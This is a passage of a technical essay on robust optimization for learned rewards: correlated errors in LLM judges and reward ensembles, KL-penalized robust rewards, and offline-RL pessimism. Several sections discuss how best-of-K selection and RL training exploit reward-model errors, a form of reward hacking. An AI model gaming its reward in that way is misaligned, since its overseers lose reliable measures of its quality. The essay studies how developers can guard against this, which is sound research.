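Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, prove a general version for smooth, concave rewards. In their model an adversary can change the probabilities of the observed data points but pays a charge for moving away from the data. A parameter $\delta$ sets how cheaply the adversary can move, and $\delta=0$ means no robustness. If the charge is relative entropy (another name for KL divergence), the planner is approximately maximizing

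$$\text{mean} - \frac{\delta}{2}\,\text{variance}$$

They show that, on new data, the loss of mean reward grows with $\delta^2$ and the reduction in variance with $\delta$. Dividing the leading terms of their theorem gives a loss of about $\delta/4$ units of mean reward for each unit of variance removed, a ratio that rises steadily from zero as $\delta$ increases.

Robustness also changes how much the chosen decision varies from one sample to the next, which adds a correction of order $\delta/n$ for $n$ data points. The correction can have either sign, and where it is positive, a little robustness improves the mean. This happened when Gotoh and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 569 breast-cancer cases. At $\delta = 0.2$, the average log-likelihood on resampled data was 1.1% better than the ordinary fit's, with 33% less variance. At $\delta = 0.4$, the two fits were about equal on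 average, and the robust one had almost 40% less variance. The correction shrinks as data accumulate, so a developer should not count on it.

In their portfolio example, however, they estimated the joint returns of ten industry portfolios from only 50 months of data, and every level of robustness lowered expected utility. Setting $\delta=3$ reduced the variance by 42% and lowered expected utility by only 0.07%.

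That 0.07% makes the loss look smaller than it is. The utility of a monthly return $R$ is $-e^{-R}$, which stays close to −1 in any ordinary month, so losing 0.07% of utility is equivalent to losing about 0.07 percentage points of return per month, or roughly 0.8 points a year. The 42% reduction in variance is also only a 24% reduction in standard deviation. Many investors would still accept the trade, but the loss is not negligible. Percentage losses can mislead in the same way for learned rewards, because adding a constant to every reward changes the percentage without changing how policies compare. It is safer to divide the loss by the gain in reward over the reference model.

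### Confidence levels and the size of the set

Researchers often choose the uncertainty set so that it contains the truth with 90%, 95% or 99% confidence. In the portfolio example, this means setting $\delta$ to 55, 58 or 63. Gotoh and colleagues judged values between 2 and 5 reasonable, and found that above 10 the lost utility clearly outweighed the benefit. In three later 50-month periods, the high-confidence portfolios had low variance but substantially lower expected utility.

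They object that a confidence level fixed in advance takes no account of the objective. The set in their example must contain the entire joint distribution of returns, including many features that barely affect the investor's decision. A 95% confidence region for all the parameters of a reward model would have the same fault. Most of the errors it allows would not change which response is best, but the worst-case calculation would select and combine those that do.

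Tuning $\delta$ for the best average result can instead give too little robustness. In the portfolio example, it selects $\delta = 0$, which means no robustness. Gotoh and colleagues recommend considering the mean and variance together.

### Learned rewards have shared errors

The budget protects the constraint with little loss of performance only because independent errors tend to cancel. Suppose instead that 200 equal coefficients share a single error, which is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. A budget of 37 covers a shared error of up to 18.5% of its maximum, so the constraint fails about 41% of the time. Even partial dependence removes most of the benefit. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of their total is 6.4 times as large as under independence. Scaling up the budget to match would take it past 200, the level that gives full protection.

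Bertsimas and Sim's stocks show how much protection disappears if all of them fall to their limits in the same crash:

| Portfolio | Mean return | Lowest simulated return | Return in the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.200 | 0.911 | 0.910 |
| Budget of 5 | 1.184 | 1.093 | 0.946 |
| Stock 1 only | 1.150 | at least 1.127 | 1.127 |

The budget of 5 costs 0.016 either way, but its protection falls from 0.18 to less than 0.04.

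Recent studies of language models as judges give an idea of how dependent such errors are. If $J$ judges have errors of equal variance and average correlation $\rho$, their average is as reliable as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. However many judges there are, this number cannot exceed $1/\rho$. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten open-weight judges which of two responses was better. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them worth only 1.41. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families were worth 2.18 independent votes on a language-inference task, with a ceiling near 2.6.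 All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found similar error patterns across the members of reward-model ensembles. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimated that panels of four scoring models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another learned score, and they prove that noise in such a score cannot be distinguished from an error the whole panel shares. Both results are for models that give scores, which are not the same as judges that vote.

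Diversity helps to some extent. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open-weight judges to six frontier judges, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83. But the enlarged panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three frontier models from different companies reached 93.3% by themselves. A developer may therefore have to trade off independence against accuracy.

A developer might hope to set the size of the uncertainty set from the disagreement within an ensemble. Afrin and Shihab show why this fails. Write each model's error as a shared part $c$ plus an individual part $u_j$, all independent of one another. Then

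$$\text{variance of the average error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

$$\text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

The error that all the models share does not affect how much they disagree, and no statistic computed from the scores alone can recover it. If a response were two points worse than supposed and every model overrated it by two more points, the scores would be the same. The developer needs outside evidence, such as careful human labels or programs that check answers, to estimate the shared error.

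### Optimization looks for the errors

Bertsimas and Sim's bound also assumes that the errors are symmetric around the estimates, whatever decision the planner makes. Selecting responses by a learned reward breaks this assumption because it favours overrated responses.

Afrin and Shihab bound the effect for a developer who samples $K$ responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. Let $v$ be the variance of the average error. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with that variance, the expected overrating of the selected response, leaving aside any error common to all responses to the prompt, is at most

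$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

For ten models whose individual errors have a standard deviation of 1, the limits are:

| | Best of 4 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Correlation of 0.21 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

With more models, the first row would eventually fall towards zero, but the second row would not fall below about 0.8 and 1.7 because the shared part of the error remains.

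The allowance for error more than doubles between the best of 4 and the best of 1,000, even though the reward models are the same. An uncertainty set that is adequate for light selection may therefore be too small for heavy selection, so a developer should calibrate it at the strength of optimization they will use. This is harder for reinforcement learning, which changes the responses the model produces. Afrin and Shihab's guarantee covers an adaptive search only if the error variance stays within its limit throughout, and they say it does not cover policy training in which this condition fails.

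### When a small amount of caution stays cheap

The second-order argument does not need independent errors. It needs a smooth optimum in the interior of the range of choices, and the KL penalty used in language-model training supplies one. With penalty strength $\tau$, the policy that maximizes penalized reward is

$$\pi_0(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

This policy gives some probability to every response that the reference model could produce, so training can always shift a little probability from one response to another. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward minus the KL penalty. Substituting the formula for $\pi_0$ shows that any other policy falls short by exactly

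$$J(\pi_0) - J(\pi) = \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Let $s(y)$ measure how uncertain the reward of response $y$ is, and subtract $\epsilon s(y)$ from that reward. For small $\epsilon$, the average uncertainty of the model's responses falls by about $\epsilon\,\mathrm{Var}(s)/\tau$, while the loss is only about $\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s)/2\tau$.

If two responses are equally likely under $\pi_0$, one with $s = 1$ and the other with $s = 0$, and $\tau = 1$, then setting $\epsilon = 0.1$ lowers the probability of the uncertain response ($s = 1$) by 2.5 percentage points and the objective by 0.00125. Setting $\epsilon = 1$ lowers the probability by 23 percentage points, about nine times as much, and the objective by 0.11, almost ninety times as much.

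The loss is of order $\epsilon^2$ for the penalized objective, but not necessarily for reward alone. At $\pi_0$, the model could still gain reward by moving further from the reference model, but the penalty offsets that gain. If the high-reward responses are also the uncertain ones, a small amount of caution lowers average reward in proportion to $\epsilon$, partly because the model ends up closer to the reference model. A developer who plots reward alone will therefore overstate the performance lost to robustness. Comparing policies at the same KL divergence removes this effect, because the nominal policy has the highest reward at that divergence and small changes to it lower reward only in proportion to $\epsilon^2$.

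Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive an uncertainty penalty from the same kind of adversary that Gotoh and colleagues use. The adversary replaces the believed distribution of a response's reward with a worse one and pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The resulting robust reward is

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

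For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this equals $\mu-\sigma^2/2\beta$, which is Gotoh and colleagues' formula with $\delta=1/\beta$. A very large $\beta$ gives the ensemble's average score, and a $\beta$ near zero gives its lowest score. Developers can choose any point between averaging and worst-case scoring by setting $\beta$.

Suppose that four reward models give a response 3 points and a fifth gives it −2:

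| $\beta$ | Robust reward | Mean minus variance$/2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.2 | −1.7 | −8.0 |

The variance formula works well for mild caution. But at $\beta = 0.2$ it scores the response far below the lowest score any of the five models gave it, and no reweighting of the models could produce a score that low. A cost curve that uses this formula can therefore look steep at its far end only because the approximation is inaccurate there. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the formula as the default for small ensembles, because the exact expression is sensitive to a single low score.

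They also set $\beta$ equal to the KL penalty $\tau$ for simplicity, while noting that the two serve different purposes. The two are better set separately when plotting how much robustness reduces performance. Otherwise, each increase in robustness also loosens the limit on how far the model moves, and the curve mixes both effects.

A choice among a few fixed options has no smooth optimum. Suppose the developer of the file-clearing assistant allows for any probability of Keepsake up to some limit. As the limit rises, the nominal cost stays at zero until the developer switches from Bold to Mixed, when it jumps to 10. It jumps again, to 50, when the developer switches to Cautious. Choosing at random between Bold and Mixed would fill the first gap with a straight line, so each point of protection, including the first, would add about 0.05 to the nominal cost.

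Many small discrete choices can together behave like one smooth choice. When a model picks the best of several responses to each of thousands of prompts, slight caution changes the pick only where two responses have nearly equal scores, so each change loses little performance. The average loss again grows with the square of the caution. This averaging doesn't apply to an agent that must commit to one of three plans for a long task.

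Even a cheap reduction in variance may leave the main danger untouched, because the calculated variance covers only the hypotheses in the set.

### Nominal value that buys no protection

Part of the measured performance loss may be avoidable. Worst-case optimization ranks choices only by their lowest score, so it ranks two choices with the same lowest score equally, even if one is better under every other hypothesis. Iancu and Trichakis pointed this out for linear problems in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* (2014). They call a worst-case optimal solution Pareto robustly optimal if no alternative does at least as well in every scenario and better in some.

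Suppose the file-clearing assistant has a fourth policy, Tidy, which makes the same list for review as Cautious but also compresses large files without losing any data. Tidy scores 65 under Space, 55 under Order and 50 under Keepsake. Cautious scores 50 under all three. Both have a worst-case value of 50, so a solver could return either one. If it returns Cautious, the nominal cost is 50 points, which is 15 more than with Tidy, and the worst-case value is no better.

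The remedy is a second optimization. The developer first finds the best worst-case value, then requires that value while maximizing a weighted average of the scores that gives every hypothesis some weight. This second step picks Tidy. Maximizing only the nominal score would also pick Tidy here, but when several choices tie on that score, it could pick one that scores lower than necessary under the other hypotheses. Iancu and Trichakis show that their versions of this step are as easy to solve as the original robust problem. In experiments on portfolios, inventory and project management, they found that the improved solutions had significant potential upside over those from classical methods.

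A KL penalty removes exact ties, because the penalized worst-case objective has a single best policy. Near-ties remain, and a training run that stops early can end at the worse of two almost equal policies. Anyone who reports a large performance loss under a robust criterion for a linear or discrete problem should run the second optimization before attributing the loss to the criterion itself.

### Sweeping the size of the uncertainty set

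The following procedure produces the whole curve. It adapts the method of Gotoh and colleagues, who resample their data to estimate how each value of $\delta$ will perform on new data.

1. Choose one number that controls the size of the set, such as $\Gamma$, $\delta$ or $1/\beta$, and keep everything else the same, including the KL divergence of the trained policies. Try zero and then values that grow by a constant factor, for example 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10 and 30. An evenly spaced grid can easily miss the cheap part of the curve.

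2. Write down a separate list of reward hypotheses for evaluation and use it at every size. If the yardstick for protection grows along with the training set, the points on the curve are not comparable. The list should include failures that people have proposed, because an ensemble cannot reveal the errors that all its members share.

3. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original comparisons, with replacement. Refit the reward models and find the robust policy at each set size. Score each policy by the original nominal objective and by every hypothesis on the evaluation list. Repeat this 25 to 50 times, as Gotoh and colleagues did, and average the results. In their inventory simulation, the resampled curve matched the shape of the true one better with 50 data points than with 10.

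4. Plot nominal cost against protection, mark the set size at each point, and show the spread across resamples. Drop any point that another one beats on both axes.

5. Read the slope between neighbouring points, which is the price of the next unit of protection. For the file-clearing assistant it is 0.05 from Bold to Mixed and 1.3 from Mixed to Cautious. Pick the largest set at which the next unit is still worth its price. A developer who cannot put a price on protection can fix the lowest acceptable nominal value instead and take the most robust policy that meets it.

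6. Train the chosen policy and the nominal one in full, and compare them on evidence that played no part in the sweep.

With seven set sizes, including zero, and 25 resamples, the third step would take 175 training runs, which few developers could do for a large model. An alternative that needs less compute is to sample one large pool of responses from the reference model and reweight it by $e^{\tilde r/\tau}$ for each robust reward. This approximates the trained policies as long as they stay close enough to the reference model for the pool to contain the responses they are likely to produce. Developers can then check the approximation with full training at two or three set sizes.

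The sixth step can be the most demanding, because it needs a measure of quality whose errors are unrelated to those of the reward models. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out scoring models from different families. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the choice of scoring model could decide which policy looked better. Afrin and Shihab also derived a statistical guarantee on the error that remains after averaging, which applies when two independent measures of quality are available. With 80 pairs of responses, the guarantee was too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

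## Estimating the cost when no new data can be collected

The last step of the sweep compares the trained policies on new data, which some developers cannot collect. A hospital cannot try untested treatments on patients to see how a policy performs, and a company may have only the ratings that users left on an older product. This is the setting of offline reinforcement learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) surveys the theory and points out that simulators are of little help in medicine, education or recommendation, because people are hard to simulate accurately.

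### The lower-confidence-bound rule

The simplest offline problem is a bandit, a one-off choice among options ("arms") whose average rewards are unknown. Suppose a help desk has tried three styles of reply and kept the users' ratings. It puts an interval of half-width $1/\sqrt n$ around each style's average rating, where $n$ is the number of ratings for that style. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the half-width is two standard errors, so each interval contains the true mean about 95% of the time.

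| Style | Ratings | Estimated mean | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| B | 100 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| C | 4 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.40 |

A greedy rule picks C, which has the highest estimate. The lower-confidence-bound rule picks A, which has the highest lower bound. This is the worst-case choice from the earlier sections, with an uncertainty set built from data. Every combination of means inside the intervals is a reward hypothesis, and a style's lower bound is its worst-case value. Choosing A over C has a nominal cost of 0.20 and a protection of 0.29.

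Suppose that the estimates for A and B are exactly right. The outcome then depends on C:

| True mean of C | Best style | Greedy choice falls short by | Pessimistic choice falls short by | True cost of pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | B | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| 0.90 | C | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The record and the nominal cost are the same in both rows, so the help desk cannot tell from the data whether caution gained or lost 0.20.

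If C's true mean is 0.50, four ratings will average 0.90 or more only about 5% of the time. But if a help desk had tried twenty such styles four times each, there would be a 68% chance that at least one averaged 0.90 or more, and the greedy rule would probably pick it.

### Three parts of the gap to the best policy

Let $V(\pi)$ be the true value of policy $\pi$ and $\hat V(\pi)$ the score that a rule gives it. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\hat\pi$ is the one the rule picks, then

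$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*)}_{\text{best policy undervalued}}+\underbrace{\hat V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\hat\pi)}_{\text{selection}}+\underbrace{\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)}_{\text{chosen policy overvalued}}$$

Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets*, give the decomposition in this form. The selection term is never positive, because the rule picks whatever has the highest score. For the help desk, the terms are:

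| Rule and true mean of C | Best undervalued | Selection | Chosen overvalued | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, 0.50 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Pessimistic, 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Greedy, 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pessimistic, 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.29 | −0.01 | 0.20 |

The greedy rule goes wrong when it overvalues the arm it chooses. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this source of error "spurious correlation", because the same data are used both to choose the policy and to evaluate it. As with proxy rewards, the arm with the highest estimate is often worse than its estimate.

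A rule that scores policies by valid lower bounds cannot overvalue its choice. Only the undervaluation of the best policy is left, so

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\le V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*)$$

The guarantee for the pessimistic rule therefore depends only on uncertainty about the best policy, even when there is little data on the bad ones. (With many arms, the intervals must be slightly wider so that all of them hold at once.) The guarantee for a greedy rule depends on the largest error across all the arms.

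Jiang and Xie note that the same argument works with any other policy in place of the best one. The pessimistic choice can be at most 0.02 worse than A, the full width of A's interval, whatever the true values of B and C. A developer with a well-tested current system can therefore be confident that the pessimistic choice will not do much worse than that system.

### From one decision to many steps

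An agent that takes many steps can also reach situations that the record barely covers. Jin and colleagues handle this by working backwards from the last step. At each step, the algorithm estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of what follows, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ for step $h$, state $s$ and action $a$, and picks the action with the highest result. If every penalty is at least as large as the error of the estimate it corrects, then over $H$ steps

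$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The factor of two arises because an estimate may already be too low by $\Gamma_h$ before the algorithm subtracts another $\Gamma_h$. The average covers only the states and actions the best policy would visit, so gaps in the data elsewhere do not affect it.

The theorem holds no matter how much of the problem the data cover, but if the best policy's actions never appear in the data, the penalties are so large that the bound is useless. If the data cover the best policy's path well, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ for $K$ recorded runs. Jin and colleagues also prove that, when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no algorithm can improve on this dependence on coverage in the worst case, apart from factors for the number of features and steps.

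The theorem does assume "compliance", meaning that the recorded rewards and next states come from the same process that the policy will face. This is the assumption most likely to fail when the objective is uncertain. Suppose that users overrate style A by 0.30 because its mistakes sound confident. Ten thousand ratings then give A a lower bound of 0.69 when its true value is 0.40, and the rule favours A because so many ratings repeat the same mistake. More data would narrow the interval around the wrong number. The theory covers errors from having too few ratings, so a developer has to guard separately against ratings that measure the wrong thing.

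The loss also depends on whether pessimism applies to each situation or to the average over situations. Suppose a developer doesn't know how much users value length, and a policy lengthens the answers to half of the prompts and shortens the rest by the same amount. Whatever the value of length, the two effects cancel in the average, so a penalty on the policy's average value is zero. Penalizing each prompt separately means treating users as if they disliked length where answers got longer and liked it where answers got shorter, which no single value of length allows. Li, Ma and Srebro show that penalties for each situation, which Jin and colleagues use, lead to a looser guarantee than a penalty on the average. But the looser guarantee holds for any mix of situations, so it still applies if users start asking different things.

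### The objection that no rule is best everywhere

Jin and colleagues describe pessimism as optimal in the worst case. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, challenge this as a reason to prefer it. They study rules that score each arm by

$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average in the data and $n_i$ its number of samples. A negative $\alpha$ gives a pessimistic rule, zero a greedy one and a positive $\alpha$ an optimistic one, which would seem pointless when there is no chance to explore. They prove that every rule with $\alpha$ in a moderate range is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, which means that its largest loss over all problems with the given sample counts is close to the smallest that any rule can achieve.

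This happens because the least-sampled arm determines the worst case. The worst case for the greedy and optimistic rules is a low true mean for C, and for the pessimistic rule it is a high one. Four ratings of C are too few for any rule to guard against both.

Xiao and colleagues also simulated problems with 100 arms. The pessimistic rule did best when the data came mostly from the best arm or mostly from the tenth best, while the optimistic rule did best when the data contained few samples of the good arms and many of the rest. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best attainable loss on every problem, so any rule does far worse than another reasonable rule on some problems.

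However, some of these problems are much more common than others. Pessimism does well if at least one good arm has plenty of data, while optimism needs plenty of data on every arm that is worse than some good one. Xiao and colleagues compare upper bounds on the loss when a random subset of the arms is well sampled. With ten arms, five of them well sampled, pessimism has the smaller upper bound in at least 251 of the 252 possible subsets. In their simulations, pessimism also had the smaller actual loss on a share of problems that approached 100% as the number of arms grew. Its advantage should be larger still on real records, since these usually come from people or systems that were trying to do well.

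Li, Ma and Srebro give an example in which the difference between the greedy and pessimistic rules is large. The best arm always gives a reward of 0.99 and makes up half of the data. Each of the others gives 1 or 0 with equal probability and is about half as common in the data as the one before. In any dataset up to a certain size, some arm will have about one sample, and the greedy rule may pick that arm if the sample is a 1. With 20 arms, the greedy rule still loses at least 0.02 on average after a million samples, while the pessimistic rule's loss keeps shrinking.

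Counting wins doesn't measure the size of the losses, however. Xiao and colleagues propose a criterion that does favour pessimism, which divides each loss by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value. A large loss therefore counts for less whenever the best arm has little data, as when C is worth 0.90. A developer who wants a model to do something that earlier models rarely did is in that position, but still bears the full loss.

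### Averaging over a prior instead

A Bayesian would use a prior to make the choice. Suppose that, before seeing any ratings, the help desk expects the true means of reply styles to follow a normal distribution around 0.50. It then moves each estimate towards 0.50, most of all for C, which has the fewest ratings. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.20, the corrected estimates are 0.70 for A, 0.74 for B and 0.66 for C. The greedy choice is now B, which was not chosen under either of the other rules. It would be C only if the prior's standard deviation exceeded 0.31, and A only if it were below 0.10.

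If the prior is right, choosing the option with the highest corrected estimate maximizes expected value by definition, so no pessimistic rule can do better on average. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) confirmed this in simulations, where the greedy policy outperformed the pessimistic one on average over many bandit problems drawn from the prior.

The size of the penalty in that comparison helps to explain the result. For $d$ features and a confidence level of $1-\delta$, the pessimistic policy subtracts this many posterior standard deviations from each estimate:

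$$\sqrt{d+2\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}+2\log(1/\delta)}$$

At 95% confidence, the penalty is 5.2 standard deviations for 10 features and 11.9 for 100. It protects against errors in every feature at once, though most of those errors have no effect on the choice. Gotoh and colleagues' objection to fixed confidence levels applies here too, and a milder penalty would presumably have lost less.

The simulation drew its problems from the same prior that the greedy policy used. A developer's prior over reward hypotheses may be badly wrong, and the simulation did not test how the two policies compare in that case.

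### When the recorded rewards are wrong

Pessimism towards actions that the data covers poorly can also protect against a wrong reward function, but only if the dataset is suitable. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on standard datasets after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. Many of the agents still performed well.

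Their explanation is that a pessimistic agent treats leaving the recorded data as the worst outcome, so it learns to stay within the data for as long as it can. In one of their small grid worlds, the agent's task is to reach a key and avoid lava. Recorded runs that touched the lava ended early, while runs that reached the key could stay there forever. An agent that avoids running out of data therefore ends up at the key under any of the three false rewards. An agent that imitated the recorded actions failed.

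The best-known pessimistic method in these experiments was Conservative Q-Learning, published in 2020. It learns the value of each action in each state, with a penalty that lowers the values of actions the data do not support. In the tasks below, simulated robots learn to move forward, and scores are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Two of the robots, the hopper and the walker, can fall over, which ends the run. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy and "random" data from an untrained one.

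| Dataset | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Walker, medium | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 57.2 | – | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 |
| Half-cheetah, random | 30.7 | – | 1.0 | −1.4 | −5.4 |

The second column of scores is needed because the researchers deleted the recorded falls from the hopper and walker data before training on false rewards. With the falls deleted from the walker data, training on the true reward did no better than training on all-zero rewards, so the gap between the walker's 81.4 and its 2.0 is not good evidence that a false reward ruined the policy. Li, Misra and colleagues suggest that the method becomes unstable without records of how runs end. With the falls deleted from the hopper data, the negated reward scored almost twice as high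 as the true reward.

The half-cheetah gives a cleaner comparison because its runs all have the same length and none ends in a fall. With medium data, false rewards lowered the score by about 14 points, and the agents performed about as well as the policy that had supplied the data. With random data, the agents learned almost nothing from false rewards. The benefit of staying close to the data depends on how good the data are, and even true rewards could not fully make up for bad data. Li, Misra and colleagues warn that relabelling the rewards will not easily remove a social bias from a policy trained this way.

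A good score for a pessimistic method may therefore come from the data rather than the objective. They recommend training the same method on false rewards as a control. If a policy scores 80 when trained on the true reward and 75 with every reward set to zero, the reward hardly affected the result, so the dataset is of little use for estimating how much hedging over rewards would lower performance.

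### How much pessimism, and who tunes it

The same experiments show that the right amount of pessimism is hard to set without new data. For Conservative Q-Learning, Li, Misra and colleagues tried penalty strengths of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 on each dataset and kept the best. With the true reward, the weakest penalty worked best on three of the five half-cheetah datasets and the strongest worked best on the other two. So a strength chosen on one dataset could be a thousand times too high for another dataset from the same robot.

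They chose the best strength of pessimism by running the trained policies in the simulator and scoring them by the true reward, even for agents trained on false rewards. A developer with only a fixed record can't run the policies or score them this way. The published scores therefore show how much performance is lost to pessimism when its strength is well tuned, and an offline developer should expect to lose more.

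Tuning on a few runs is also subject to the winner's curse. One setting of another pessimistic method averaged 101 over the two runs used for tuning but 59 over ten new runs.

Later methods tried to avoid the explicit penalty. Implicit Q-Learning, published in 2021, has none, yet when trained on the medium data with false rewards, it kept the walker upright for 739 to 977 of 1,000 steps. Conservative Q-Learning, which has an explicit penalty, kept it upright for 87 to 322. An explicit penalty is neither necessary nor sufficient for cautious behaviour, so the penalty's strength is a poor measure of a policy's robustness.

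### Preference data

Language-model developers usually have comparisons rather than ratings, and comparisons show only how far apart two rewards are. If one kind of response beat another in a share $p$ of $n$ comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model gives an estimated difference in reward and a standard error of

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

Suppose that careful answers beat the current model's answers in 6,000 of 10,000 comparisons, and bold answers beat them in 8 of 10:

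| Response | Estimated gain over current answers | Standard error | Lower bound (two standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Bold | 1.39 | 0.79 | −0.19 |

As with the help desk, the greedy rule picks bold answers and the pessimistic rule picks careful ones, but the pessimistic choice now depends on the reference. If the developer measured gains relative to bold answers, those answers would have a gain of zero with no uncertainty, the lower bound for careful answers would be −2.6, and the pessimistic rule would pick bold answers from the same data. A developer who reports the performance cost of pessimism on preference data must therefore say which behaviour was the reference. The current model's answers are a natural choice, because the aim is usually to avoid making things worse.

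When one response wins nearly every comparison, the results also provide little information about how much better it is. Ten thousand comparisons with a 99% win rate give a standard error of 0.10, five times the standard error from ten thousand evenly split comparisons. A lower-bound rule therefore penalizes a response partly because it is so much better than its rival that the margin is hard to measure.

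In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), Zhu, Jordan and Jiao extended the theory to rewards learned from comparisons. They proved two results for rewards that are linear in known features. The usual fitted reward converges to the true one, but a policy trained on it can still fail where a pessimistic version succeeds, provided the data cover good behaviour. There is no simple formula for a large reward model's uncertainty, which is one reason developers use ensembles of reward models.

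The argument also works with a KL penalty. The developer can calculate the penalty exactly, so it cancels wherever the decomposition compares a policy's true value with its estimate. The gap still depends only on uncertainty about the rewards of the best policy, which is now the one with the highest value once the penalty is subtracted. Xiong and colleagues analysed this version of the problem in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*.

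The penalty also limits how far the best policy can move from the data. If rewards vary by at most $R$ for a given prompt, the best penalized policy makes no response more than $e^{R/\tau}$ times as likely as the reference model does. For $R=2$, that is a factor of 7.4 when $\tau=1$ and 485 million when $\tau=0.1$. Comparisons of the reference model's own responses therefore cover the best policy reasonably well when the penalty is strong, but when it is weak, the best policy may consist largely of responses that no annotator has seen.

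### From a bound to an estimate of the loss

None of these guarantees gives the performance lost to pessimism, because they bound the gap to the best policy rather than to the policy the developer would otherwise have used. Subtracting one rule's bound from another's doesn't bound the difference in performance between the two rules.

The bounds are also loose. When the record covers the best policy's path, Jin and colleagues bound the gap by a constant times

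$$d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(4dHK/\xi)}{K}}$$

where $\xi$ is the probability that the bound fails. Take 10 features, 20 steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, a million recorded runs and $\xi=0.05$. Even if the unspecified constant is only one, the formula gives 61, although no policy can lose more than 20. Lowering it to 1 would take about five billion runs. The formula shows how the loss should shrink with more data, but a developer cannot read an amount from it.

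A more direct approach is to estimate each policy's value from the record by reweighting, which Jiang and Xie describe. Let $\pi_D$ be the policy that collected the data. Each recorded run counts in proportion to how much more likely the new policy $\pi$ was to produce its actions:

$$\text{weight}=\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_D(a_h\mid s_h)}$$

Companies use this method for single decisions, where it works, but it becomes impractical over long sequences. If the recorded runs chose randomly between two actions at each step and the new policy always makes one particular choice, only about one run in a million matches the new policy for 20 steps. Methods that estimate the value of each state need far fewer runs, but they rely on stronger assumptions about the functions that the developer fits.

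For the help desk, reweighting adds nothing, because only four ratings concern C. What the record does support is a range. If the intervals for A and C both hold, the true cost of choosing A instead of C is between

$$0.40-0.71=-0.31\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.40-0.69=0.71$$

If ratings cannot exceed 1, the upper end falls to 0.31. A developer should report the range alongside the nominal cost of 0.20, because the range includes both a substantial gain and a substantial loss. The range also shows that more ratings of C would be more useful than more ratings of A. If C's average stayed at 0.90, another 24 ratings of C would be enough to separate its interval from A's, whereas another 10,000 ratings of A would change almost nothing.

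## Measuring the cost in language-model training

Unlike the help desk, a language-model developer can generate as many new responses as they want, so they don't have to guess from old records how a new policy would behave. They still lack a true score for those responses, so researchers use a gold reward instead.

### The gold-reward procedure

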